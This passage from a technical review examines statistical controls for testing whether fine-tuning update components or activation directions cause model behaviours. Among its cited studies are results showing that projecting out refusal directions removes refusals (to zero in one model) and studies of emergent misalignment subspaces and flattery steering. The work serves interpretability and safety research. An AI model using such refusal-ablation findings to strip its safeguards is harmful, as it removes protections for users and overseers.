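The prompts and the programs that extracted answers differed too. The length limit probably does not explain the disagreement on GPQA, because with a limit of 4,096 tokens Altaf still measured 25.6 per cent for the unedited model and 25.4 per cent for Timber at λ = 0.2.

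The best argument for Timber is how consistent its gains are. Removing the tail entirely (λ = 0) raised the five-benchmark average in all seven models, by 0.2 to 1.4 points. If the edit did nothing and each difference were equally likely to go either way, the chance of seven gains would be 1 in 128. This version has no λ to choose, so tuning cannot explain these gains. For the version with λ above 0, the team describes choosing the setting on AIME, but the reported setting was also the best of the three on these same benchmarks in all seven models, so those gains may be slightly overstated.

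The clearest result is for Llama-3.1-8B, which Altaf did not test. Its average rose from 53.5 to 55.2 at λ = 0.2 and to 53.8 at λ = 0.5, but fell to 53.2 at λ = 0.8, so the stronger edits (those with lower λ) helped more. Nearly four-fifths of the gain at λ = 0.2 came from HellaSwag, where the score rose from 75.7 to 82.4. Sampling error is unlikely to explain that rise because HellaSwag is a large benchmark.

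For Qwen3-0.6B, the two studies mostly agree. Wu and colleagues' averages rose by only 0.2 points at λ = 0 and 0.3 at λ = 0.2, and Altaf's tests were too small to detect gains of that size. Wu and colleagues report a larger gain of 1.3 points at λ = 0.8, which comes mainly from a five-point rise on GPQA. This is the weakest edit they tried, because the tail keeps 80 per cent of its strength. The gain is probably largely noise, since it appears mostly at this setting and on 198 questions where the model is near chance.

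Wu and colleagues tested uniform shrinking on Llama-3.2-1B. A factor of 0.95 slightly improved the average, and smaller factors quickly lowered it below the unedited model's. This conflicts with Altaf's gain at 0.75, but Altaf used a different model and different benchmarks. Wu and colleagues' average also included a test of instruction following, which İrsoy and colleagues found to decline. Wu and colleagues also tried eight other cutoffs on Qwen3-8B, which gave averages from 73.8 to 74.6, with no regular pattern. The unedited model scored 74.1 and Timber 74.8, so the gain from the chosen cutoff is about as large as the spread among the others.

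An exact control for Timber would weaken randomly chosen components that hold the same 1 per cent of the energy. Uniform shrinking is hard to use at this size because it would multiply the update by only about 0.995. In Qwen3-0.6B, that changes a typical weight by less than 0.1 per cent, and bf16 rounding erased most of the change when Altaf tried it.

### An equal-norm comparison in the activations

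Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, provide a good model for matched random controls, although they did not study fine-tuning. They reworded multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B had answered correctly and collected 72 cases in which the rewording made it fail, 12 for each of six kinds of rewording. For each case they took the activation at the last prompt token in layer 54, once for the original question and once for the reworded one. The difference, c = h_original − h_reworded, points from the failing state back to the working one. They compared three changes to the failing state:

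- the targeted correction, 0.5c;
- a random vector x scaled to the same length, 0.5‖c‖x/‖x‖;
- a random vector with its part along c removed, x − (x·c)c/‖c‖², then scaled to the same length.

Each case had eight draws of each random control. The score margin is the correct option's score minus that of its closest competitor.

| Change | Failures corrected (%) | Mean change in score margin |
|---|---|---|
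| Targeted | 51.4 | +2.153 |
| Random | 2.78 | +0.013 |
| Random, perpendicular to c | 1.56 | −0.005 |

The lengths agreed to within 0.1 per cent. The targeted correction beat the average random change in 70 of 72 cases and the average perpendicular change in all 72. Reporting the margin as well as the corrected answers matters, because a control could move many answers most of the way to correct without changing which answer is chosen.

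Hu and colleagues point out a remaining confound. If the failing and working states are a distance D apart, the targeted correction halves that distance, while a perpendicular step of the same length increases it to D√(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12D. The targeted correction could therefore work because it moves the model closer to a state known to give the right answer, regardless of what the direction represents.

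The experiments on Gemma 4 31B also matched the final distance from the working state, using mirror images as controls. Let e be the unit vector towards the working state and d a unit correction taken from another question. The mirrored direction is 2(e·d)e − d. If e = (1, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the mirrored direction is (0.6, −0.8). A step along it makes the same progress towards the working state as an equal step along d, and ends at the same distance from it. In the main comparison, which took d from a different kind of rewording, the mirrored directions reduced the gap in a later layer more than the real ones in 38 of 48 cases. Of 96 attempts to correct failures, the real directions succeeded five times and the mirrored ones three. Corrections taken from other questions therefore had no clear advantage over controls matched for progress and distance.

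The mirror control cannot settle the original Qwen result because the mirror image of e is e itself. A step of length 0.5D can end 0.5D from the working state in only one direction, so no control in another direction can match both the step's length and its final distance from the working state.

Ablating part of a fine-tuning update has a similar confound. If a component holds half the update's energy, removing it leaves the weights 0.71‖ΔW‖ from the base model, while a random change of the same size leaves them about 1.22‖ΔW‖ away. Removing other components with the same total energy is a better control than random noise, because it matches both the size of the change and the remaining distance to the base model.

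### When a random direction is too weak a rival

Two random directions in n dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√n, so a random steering vector is nearly perpendicular to every direction the model uses for a given behaviour. It may also have little effect on anything else. If the tested direction has a larger effect than a random one, this shows only that the tested direction is not arbitrary.

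*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) built stricter controls for a direction that made Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with users' false claims. It matched the control directions to this one by their effect on unrelated prompts instead of by length. It measured that effect with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the steered model's next-token probabilities move away from the original ones. For a small push of length c along a unit vector v, the divergence is about ½c²vᵀFv, where F (the Fisher information matrix) describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. If vᵀFv is a quarter as large for a random direction as for the steering direction, the random push must be twice as long to disturb the model equally.

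The controls were 320 directions of each of three types. The first type was isotropic, meaning random over all directions. The second was random within the space spanned by the eight directions along which the activations vary most. The tested direction is the average of the differences dᵢ between paired examples, and the third type averaged the same differences with random signs, (1/n)Σ±dᵢ. The tested direction had an effect of 4.23.

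| Rival directions | Typical cosine with the tested direction | 95th percentile of effect | Draws that beat the tested direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Within the top eight activation directions | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Random signs | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The tested direction passed against the first two types of control but narrowly missed the preset significance threshold against random signs. All four random-sign draws that beat it had cosines above 0.80 with it, so they nearly duplicated it. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines, because a nearly perpendicular control is easy to beat and one that mostly repeats the tested direction can hide a real effect.

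Singular vectors avoid this trade-off. The output singular vectors of one ΔW are perpendicular to each other, but they all come from the same training run and matrix. Steering along u₇ is therefore a stricter control for u₁ than steering along a random direction, and u₇ has no component along u₁. Steering along u₇ can still produce the behaviour if both directions contribute to it, which would show that u₁ is not special.

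Controls built from real activations can reveal effects that random ones miss. In a later experiment, Hu and colleagues corrected the output of one attention layer on a new set of reworded questions, with the answer options in four different orders. The targeted correction fixed 16 of 37 failures, while random directions fixed none in 148 attempts. Corrections taken from other questions with the same correct letter fixed 10 of 148, compared with 4 of 148 for those with a different letter. The random control alone would not have suggested that some of the effect might come from pushing the model towards a letter.

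A random edit can also be too strong a control, depending on the claim. Altaf's random updates destroyed most of the model's maths ability, so almost any useful update would outperform them in a test of whether an edit improves maths. But in a test of whether removing a component destroys maths, they would do as much damage as removing it, even if the component were essential.

### How many random draws

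A single random direction can be a misleading control because it has effects of its own. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo towards and away from social events in stories. At one of the higher strengths, a random perpendicular direction lowered the measured rate by 6.6 percentage points. Steering changed the rate by +23.7 and −17.8 points relative to this control, and by +17.1 and −24.4 points relative to no steering. Steering moved the rate the intended way with either baseline, but steering towards social events looks stronger than steering away only when the random direction is the baseline.

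The number of draws needed depends on the claim. If none of B random directions does as well as the tested one, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so eight draws cannot give a p-value below 0.11. Luo and colleagues first used 100 draws of each type, but after correcting for three comparisons, their smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or 0.03. They needed about 300 draws for any result to meet their threshold of 0.01. Hu and colleagues needed only eight per case because they compared averages across 72 cases and did not rank the tested direction among the draws.

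For averages, a few draws may be enough to show how much the control varies. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random directions. With the original answer format, its standardised steering effect averaged 4.94 and ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06 across draws. Altaf used only two Gaussian draws and one with the real singular values, because each required evaluating a whole modified model. That is enough to assess a drop of about 55 points, but would not be enough to assess the gains of about one point in the Timber dispute.

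### Damage outside the target behaviour

Any single measure of damage can be misleading. In Altaf's experiment, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 18.1 to 33.1 with the random updates and to 50.1 with the real one. The real update looks more harmful by this measure because a model tuned as an assistant no longer predicts plain web text well. By the maths scores, the random updates were more harmful. A damage check should therefore include tasks that the tuned model is meant to perform, in the format it was trained to use.

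*How Far Can You Steer?* sets a limit on damage before testing. It chooses the strongest useful steering that keeps the lower end of the 95 per cent interval on three general benchmarks within an allowed loss, then tests that setting once on new questions. With an allowed loss of 1 percentage point, 37.5 per cent of the settings passed both the behaviour test and the damage test on new data. With 3 points, 72.7 per cent passed. Some settings that met the limits still harmed abilities outside the three benchmarks.

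One way to match a random control to the direction under test is to strengthen each until it lowers performance on unrelated tasks by the same set amount, and then compare their effects on the behaviour. If the tested direction has the larger effect, the reason can't be that it disturbed the model more.

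## Ranking components by effect and testing the ranking on held-out data

Matched controls can show that one component matters more than a comparable alternative. The claim that the leading directions control a behaviour is stronger because it concerns the whole ranking. If it is true, a component's rank should predict how much removing it changes the behaviour on prompts not used to produce the ranking. Any other score for ranking components can be tested the same way, as long as it is computed without the test data.

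Ranking the parts of a network by effect instead of size is an old idea. Xu traces it to a 1990 pruning method called optimal brain damage, which scored each parameter by how much deleting it would raise the training error. Pruning the lowest-scoring parameters first did less damage than pruning the smallest first.

Singular values are convenient because they require no data, and some methods assume that they measure importance. *FlexLoRA* (2026) prunes the components with the smallest singular values and justifies this with a score, −p log p, where p is the component's share of the energy. The score rises with p only up to about 0.37, so in a concentrated update the strongest component can score below a weaker one. The score also doesn't include any measurement of behaviour. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) removed single directions from attention matrices and found that performance dropped more when the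 removed direction had a larger singular value. But these were pretrained matrices, and the result may not hold for updates.

### A protocol for testing a ranking

1. Divide the prompts into a scoring set and a test set, keeping reworded versions of the same prompt together.
2. Score every component on the scoring set and fix the order. Record the singular-value order as a rival.
3. Remove each component from the fine-tuned model in turn, and measure the change in behaviour on the test set.
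4. Compute the rank correlation between each order and the measured effects.
5. Remove the k top-ranked components together, and compare the effect with that of many random groups with the same number of components and similar energy.

Steps 4 and 5 can give conflicting results. If a ranking identifies the few components that matter most but orders the rest no better than chance, the top-k result will be strong and the correlation weak.

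Step 3 can take a lot of compute. A rank-16 adapter on seven matrices in each of 32 layers has 3,584 components, so testing each one on 100 prompts requires 358,400 answers. Removing components in groups with similar scores reduces the compute needed. So does measuring the log-probability of fixed answers, which is also more sensitive to small effects.

Noise in the measured effects limits how well even a perfect ranking can correlate with them. To estimate the limit, an experimenter can measure the effects separately on two halves of the test set. If the two sets of measurements correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the full set is about 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, and a perfect ranking would correlate with the measured effects at about √0.67 = 0.82.

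### An invented example

Suppose an update has five components, and the behaviour is refusing harmful requests. The last two columns show how many percentage points the refusal rate falls after removing each component. All the numbers are made up.

| Component | Singular value | Fall on the scoring set | Fall on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | −15 | −18 |
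| 4 | 2 | 22 | 26 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 8 |

Component 1 holds 62 per cent of the energy and has almost no effect. Removing component 3 makes the model refuse more often.

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a component's two ranks and n is the number of components. The correlation with the test effect is −0.3 for the singular value and 0.9 for the scoring-set effect. If the experimenter ignored the sign of the scores, component 3 would move from last place to third, and the correlation of 0.9 would fall to 0.6.

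If the components' effects add, removing the top two by singular value lowers refusals by 24 points, removing the top two by score lowers them by 46, and removing a random pair lowers them by 16 on average. But five components are too few for a real test, because a random order would reach a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4 per cent of the time, and a randomly chosen pair would be the best one a tenth of the time.

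### Singular-value order against measured effects

Few studies have tested a spectral ranking of update components on held-out behaviour. Some compute the components but do not intervene on them. *The Weight of Silence*, for instance, saves the singular vectors of its chess update and leaves removing the dominant ones to later work.

In *ReGRA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed one component at a time from rank-16 LoRA adapters. Removing the component with the largest singular value lowered Llama-3-8B's score by 3.97 percentage points on each of two versions of a programming benchmark, and Qwen3-8B's maths score by 8.03 points. Most other removals had far smaller effects, and some slightly raised the score. In a separate test that kept only the components with the k largest singular values, accuracy was highest at k = 3. The top component mattered most in these adapters, but among the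 rest, singular value was a poor guide to whether a component helped.

In a second experiment, they trained a rank-8 adapter, froze it, and trained another on top to learn directions that the first had missed. They then tested each of the second adapter's components separately, adding the same-ranked component in every matrix. On six maths benchmarks, the third component alone raised Llama's average by 2.91 points, more than the 1.27 points from all eight together. The fourth and sixth also helped, while the other five, including the strongest, slightly lowered the average. In the programming adapter, seven of the eight components helped when added alone.

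Li and colleagues measured these effects on the benchmarks themselves, with one evaluation per condition, so 2.91 points is probably an overestimate. If none of eight components had an effect and each measurement had a random error of 1 point, the best component would still appear to gain about 1.4 points. Choosing the component on three of the maths benchmarks and testing it on the other three would remove this bias.

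*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) used held-out prompts but decomposed activations instead of weights. Nakamura decomposed a matrix of differences between an instruction-tuned model's activations and its base model's on 200 harmful requests, then projected out the leading directions in a band of middle layers and counted refusals on 100 new harmful requests. The table shows refusal rates in per cent.

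| Model | Unedited | Three strongest directions removed | Three random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 80 | 94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 54 | 95 |

In all three models, the leading directions mattered more than random ones. Nakamura also concludes from the Llama results that the order of the singular values is not the order of causal effect. Removing the first direction alone lowered refusals to 84 per cent, removing the second left them at 99, and removing the third, fourth or fifth left them at 94. The difference between 99 and 94 is only five answers, and removing three random directions also gave 94, so these numbers do not establish how the directions after the first rank. Better evidence for the conclusion is that removing the five leading directions left refusals at 92 per cent, higher than removing the leading three. If each direction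 contributed separately and in order of strength, removing more of them could not raise refusals.

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) ranked components across matrices by removing them one at a time and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. Each adapted matrix had a single component. Removing MLP components had more effect than removing attention components. Benchmark tests agreed with this result. The model still performed better than its base model without any of the attention components, but removing all the MLP components severely damaged its performance. However, the ranking method counts every change in the text, so a component that controls tone could rank above one that controls whether the answer is right.

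### Spectral Surgery: scores from 128 examples

Tian and colleagues computed their sensitivity scores on 128 calibration examples and tested the edited adapters on benchmarks. They trained rank-16 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and rescaled the singular values in each layer's two matrices that write to the residual stream, which came to 1,024 values in Llama and 1,152 in Qwen.

Three of their edits use the scores. Hard selection strengthens the components with the largest absolute scores and weakens those with the smallest. A smooth version does this gradually. The signed edit weakens a component if strengthening it would raise the calibration loss, and strengthens it if that would lower the loss. The random edit applies the multipliers from hard selection to randomly chosen components. Scores are in per cent.

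| Model and benchmark | Unedited | Random | Hard selection | Smooth | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, school maths (GSM8K) | 65.7 | 66.1 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 61.4 |
| Llama, programming (HumanEval) | 48.8 | 48.8 | 48.8 | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| Llama, following instructions (IFEval) | 30.5 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 31.2 | 22.3 |
| Llama, common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 74.0 | 74.3 | 73.6 | 73.5 | 78.4 |
| Qwen, school maths | 81.5 | 81.0 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.6 |
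| Qwen, programming | 48.8 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen, following instructions | 59.0 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 55.2 | 17.3 |
| Qwen, common sense | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 85.3 |

Hard selection beat its random control in only two of the eight rows. The smooth and signed edits each beat the random edit in four. Most of the gains are small. For example, Qwen with the signed edit solved three more of HumanEval's 164 problems than Qwen with the random edit. The only substantial gain over the random edit is 4.1 points, for Llama on CommonsenseQA.

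Tian and colleagues point out that the best edit beat the unedited adapter in seven of the eight cases, but chance would produce about the same result. If each of the four edits independently had an even chance of beating the adapter, at least one would do so in an average of 7.5 of the eight cases. In one of the seven successes, only the random edit beat the adapter.

### Why calibration scores can mislead

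A mismatch between the calibration loss and the benchmark explains part of this. IFEval checks strict requirements, such as a minimum number of words, while the calibration loss measures how well the model predicts reference answers word by word, so a component can improve one and worsen the other. More calibration data did not help Qwen, whose IFEval score after the signed edit was 18.1 per cent with 64 examples and 17.3 per cent with 128. Limiting the size of the edit mattered more, since the score fell to 1.7 per cent without the constraint on the sum of the singular values. The large gain came on CommonsenseQA, where the training data and the benchmark matched, but Qwen did not improve there despite the same match.

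We should also expect weak scores from a well-trained adapter on mathematical grounds. LoRA training stops changing the factors A and B when BᵀG = 0 and GAᵀ = 0, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the update. Every output direction uᵢ is a combination of the columns of B, so uᵢᵀG = 0, and the sensitivity uᵢᵀGvᵢ on the training data is zero for every component, whether essential or useless. Real runs stop before this point, but the closer they come to it, the more the signed score reflects noise and differences between the calibration and training data.

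Taking the absolute value of each example's gradient before averaging avoids a score of zero, but the score then measures how large the individual gradients are, even if they have opposite signs. Optimal Brain Damage used second derivatives because the first derivative is zero at a minimum. For an update, an experimenter could also use second derivatives, remove each component in turn and measure the effect on the scoring set, or take the gradient of a behavioural score that training did not directly optimise.

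### Rankings that predicted effects on new prompts

Gradient scores can work under other conditions. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, scored each weight w by w·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss on a harmful answer. A negative score predicts that deleting the weight makes the harmful answer less likely. They kept the sign of the score, excluded weights that mattered for ordinary tasks, and deleted the top-ranked 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of all weights, which is about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

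They computed the scores on one collection of harmful requests and tested the model on another. Deleting the top-ranked weights made harmful answers much rarer, even under attacks that bypass refusal. Deleting the next-ranked weights or random weights of similar magnitude did not have this effect. The comparison with the next-ranked weights is particularly useful because it tests the order near the top, not just whether high-scoring weights differ from random ones.

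Orgad and colleagues also tested the method on later training. They used one narrow set of harmful advice to identify weights, deleted those weights from the original model, and then fine-tuned it on a different set. In most cases this reduced emergent misalignment, while the model still learned the narrow behaviour. They ranked the weights of the whole model, so their results support signed, behaviour-specific scores in general but do not test the spectrum of an update.

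*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* comes close to the full protocol, but uses attention heads instead of singular components. It used three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. On 50 prompts, it ranked 368 heads by how far each head's output moved the base model along a misalignment direction. It then replaced the top five heads' outputs with the base model's and sampled 16 answers to each of nine other prompts. The controls were ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

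| Training data | Unedited | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The selected heads did better than all ten random sets in every model. With ten sets, the p-value for one model cannot be lower than 1/11, and nine prompts is a small sample. However, the effects in the financial and sports models are large. The study did not remove lower-ranked heads one by one, so its results support only the top of the ranking.

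It also compared the rankings between models and found Spearman correlations of 0.46 to 0.60. All three rankings used the same 50 prompts and the medical model's answers to them. Part of the agreement may therefore come from the shared prompts, and ranking each model's components on different prompts would show how much.

### Cross-fitting

With few prompts, a single split wastes half the data, and its result depends on which prompts land in which half. Cross-fitting repeats the experiment with the halves swapped, so every prompt is used once to choose a direction and once to test one.

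*From Behavior to Mechanism* (August 2026) did this for Llama-3.3-70B's tendency to answer some requests with a clarifying question instead of carrying them out. The study used 50 of its 100 prompts to compute the mean difference in activations between the two kinds of response, then projected this direction out while the model answered the other 50. The table shows how many of 50 answers were clarifying questions.

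| Test half | Unedited | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second | 23 | 5 | 23 |

The study ran the same prompts under all three conditions, so it used McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose outcome changed. In the first half, 14 prompts stopped getting a clarifying question and 2 started getting one. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability 0.004. In the second half, 18 prompts changed one way and none the other, which would occur with probability 0.000008 under the same assumption.

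The two fitted directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so the result does not depend on a few unusual prompts. However, the study used all 100 prompts to choose the layer. It took the direction from layer 40 because a classifier trained and evaluated on the full set predicted the behaviour well from activations there. Using the full set probably made little difference, since the classifier did about equally well from layer 36 to layer 76. A stricter test would choose the layer separately within each half.

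This direction comes from activations in an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The same design would suit an update's components. A researcher would rank them on one half of the prompts, test the removal of the top few on the other half, and then swap the halves. If different components ranked highest on each half, the ranking would be unstable even if both removals worked.

### Subtracting opposite fine-tunes

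A fine-tuning update includes changes unrelated to the behaviour being studied, and ranking its components does not remove them. Subtracting one update from another before ranking is meant to do so. Suppose one fine-tune teaches a behaviour and a second, on otherwise similar data, teaches its opposite. If their updates are c + b and c − b, where c is the change they share and b is the change specific to the behaviour, the difference is 2b. Changes due to the format, topic and length of the training answers should mostly cancel.

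*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) describes two methods of this kind. Preference Vectors subtracts the weights of a DPO model trained on reversed preferences from those of one trained on the real preferences. Contrastive weight steering takes the difference in weights between two models fine-tuned for opposite behaviours, such as flattery and frankness, and adds a multiple of it to a model's weights.

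Tests of contrastive weight steering used questions quite different from the narrow sets of simple questions used in training. On flattery, the weight directions changed the content of answers, while a direction added to the activations often changed only the tone. Cosine similarity between other models' updates and a direction for "evil" behaviour also separated models trained on data that causes emergent misalignment from control models, with a few exceptions. This comparison used no examples of misaligned answers.

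These held-out tests evaluate a whole direction in weight space and don't show which of its components matter. The difference of two rank-16 adapters can have rank 32, and we would still need to test whether its leading singular directions control the behaviour. The cancellation is imperfect because two runs never share exactly the same c, and "opposite" training data may differ in more than the intended behaviour. The developers checked for side effects mainly with narrow multiple-choice tests.

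Activations provide independent evidence that comparing changes across types of prompt can identify a relevant direction when ranking by strength does not. Nakamura compared the strongest direction of the activation change between base and tuned models with a known refusal direction. The cosine similarity was 0.34 in Llama, 0.39 in Gemma and 0.18 in Qwen. After subtracting the average change on harmless requests, it rose to 0.77, 0.86 and 0.50. Before the subtraction, the strongest direction had mostly reflected a shift that instruction tuning causes on every prompt.

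### The part of the update that every input shares

For some behaviours, the shift common to all inputs may be the important part. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, calculated μ, the average input to each adapted matrix on data the adapter had not seen, and split the adapter's output into ΔWμ, which is the same for every input, and a remainder that varies. In terms of the SVD,

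ΔWμ = Σ σᵢ(vᵢ·μ)uᵢ.

This ranking weights each component by its strength and by how much an average input activates it, so a strong component that responds only to rare inputs contributes little.

One study tested rank-8 adapters on 18 models and 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. Keeping only the constant part of the adapter's output preserved 85 per cent of the gain from fine-tuning. Subtracting the constant part preserved 61 per cent, and two other ways of removing it preserved 84 and 75 per cent. The constant part is therefore close to sufficient for these tasks but not necessary, because the rest of the output can also produce most of the gain. It was more important for traits such as answering in a particular language, where removing it left only 33 per cent of the gain.

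Gröger and colleagues also report that an adapter moves different inputs in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.91 to the shared shift on the tasks. An adapter with random weights reached 0.84, so much of this similarity is not learned. Activations have a large common part, which any matrix turns into a common output, so the interventions are better evidence than the cosine.

The average also depends on the inputs. *How Many Ranks Does a Token Need?* (2026) studied adapters that switch components on and off for each token. On questions from the training domain, 8.7 per cent of token-matrix pairs had no active component, compared with 21.4 per cent on general exam questions. A ranking made in one domain may therefore fail in another because the components are inactive there.

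### Subspaces that recur across fine-tunes

Several training sets produce emergent misalignment, and a direction shared by all the resulting updates is a plausible cause. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* (2025) reports that updates from different harmful datasets have relatively high cosine similarities and overlapping low-dimensional subspaces. Models with weights interpolated between two such fine-tunes remained coherent and broadly misaligned.

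The overlap alone is weak evidence, because Altaf's updates from unrelated kinds of text also overlapped. The high cosine here is better evidence, because the cosine between Altaf's updates was close to zero. The interpolation result may mean that the common part of the two updates causes the misalignment, since their midpoint keeps that part at full strength and halves the rest. Alternatively, the halved separate parts may be enough to cause it. Adding only the common part to the base model would distinguish these explanations.

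*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested a recurring subspace more thoroughly, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It extracted the subspace before any harmful fine-tuning, by running the model on identical answers preceded by instructions that described the speaker as reckless or careful. Subspaces from four topics overlapped by 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones. Fine-tunes on harmful medical, financial and sports advice moved the activations in similar directions, scoring 0.90 on a sharing index, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Fine-tunes on harmless advice would be a stricter comparison than random adapters.

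Projecting the subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while projecting out a random subspace left them at 27.5 per cent. But the model also failed to learn the narrow harmful behaviour it was being trained on. Projecting the subspace out after fine-tuning removed only 36 per cent of the misalignment, so the subspace mattered more for learning the misalignment than for producing it afterwards.

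The same subspace was of little use for controlling misalignment through the weights. Blocking weight changes along it during training left misalignment at 26.6 per cent, compared with 26.7 without the block. The subspace accounted for only 0.3 per cent of the finished updates by size, and subtracting that part did not selectively reduce misalignment.

The study also built a second subspace directly from the weight updates of the three fine-tuned models. Preventing a new fine-tune from writing to this subspace lowered the model's preference for misaligned answers by 0.54 on a log-probability scale, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. The evidence for this reduction is borderline (p = 0.052 when each prompt counts as one observation), and the constraint also weakened the model's ability to portray a harmful character on request. The study did not remove this subspace from a finished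 model, so it did not test whether a trained model depends on it.
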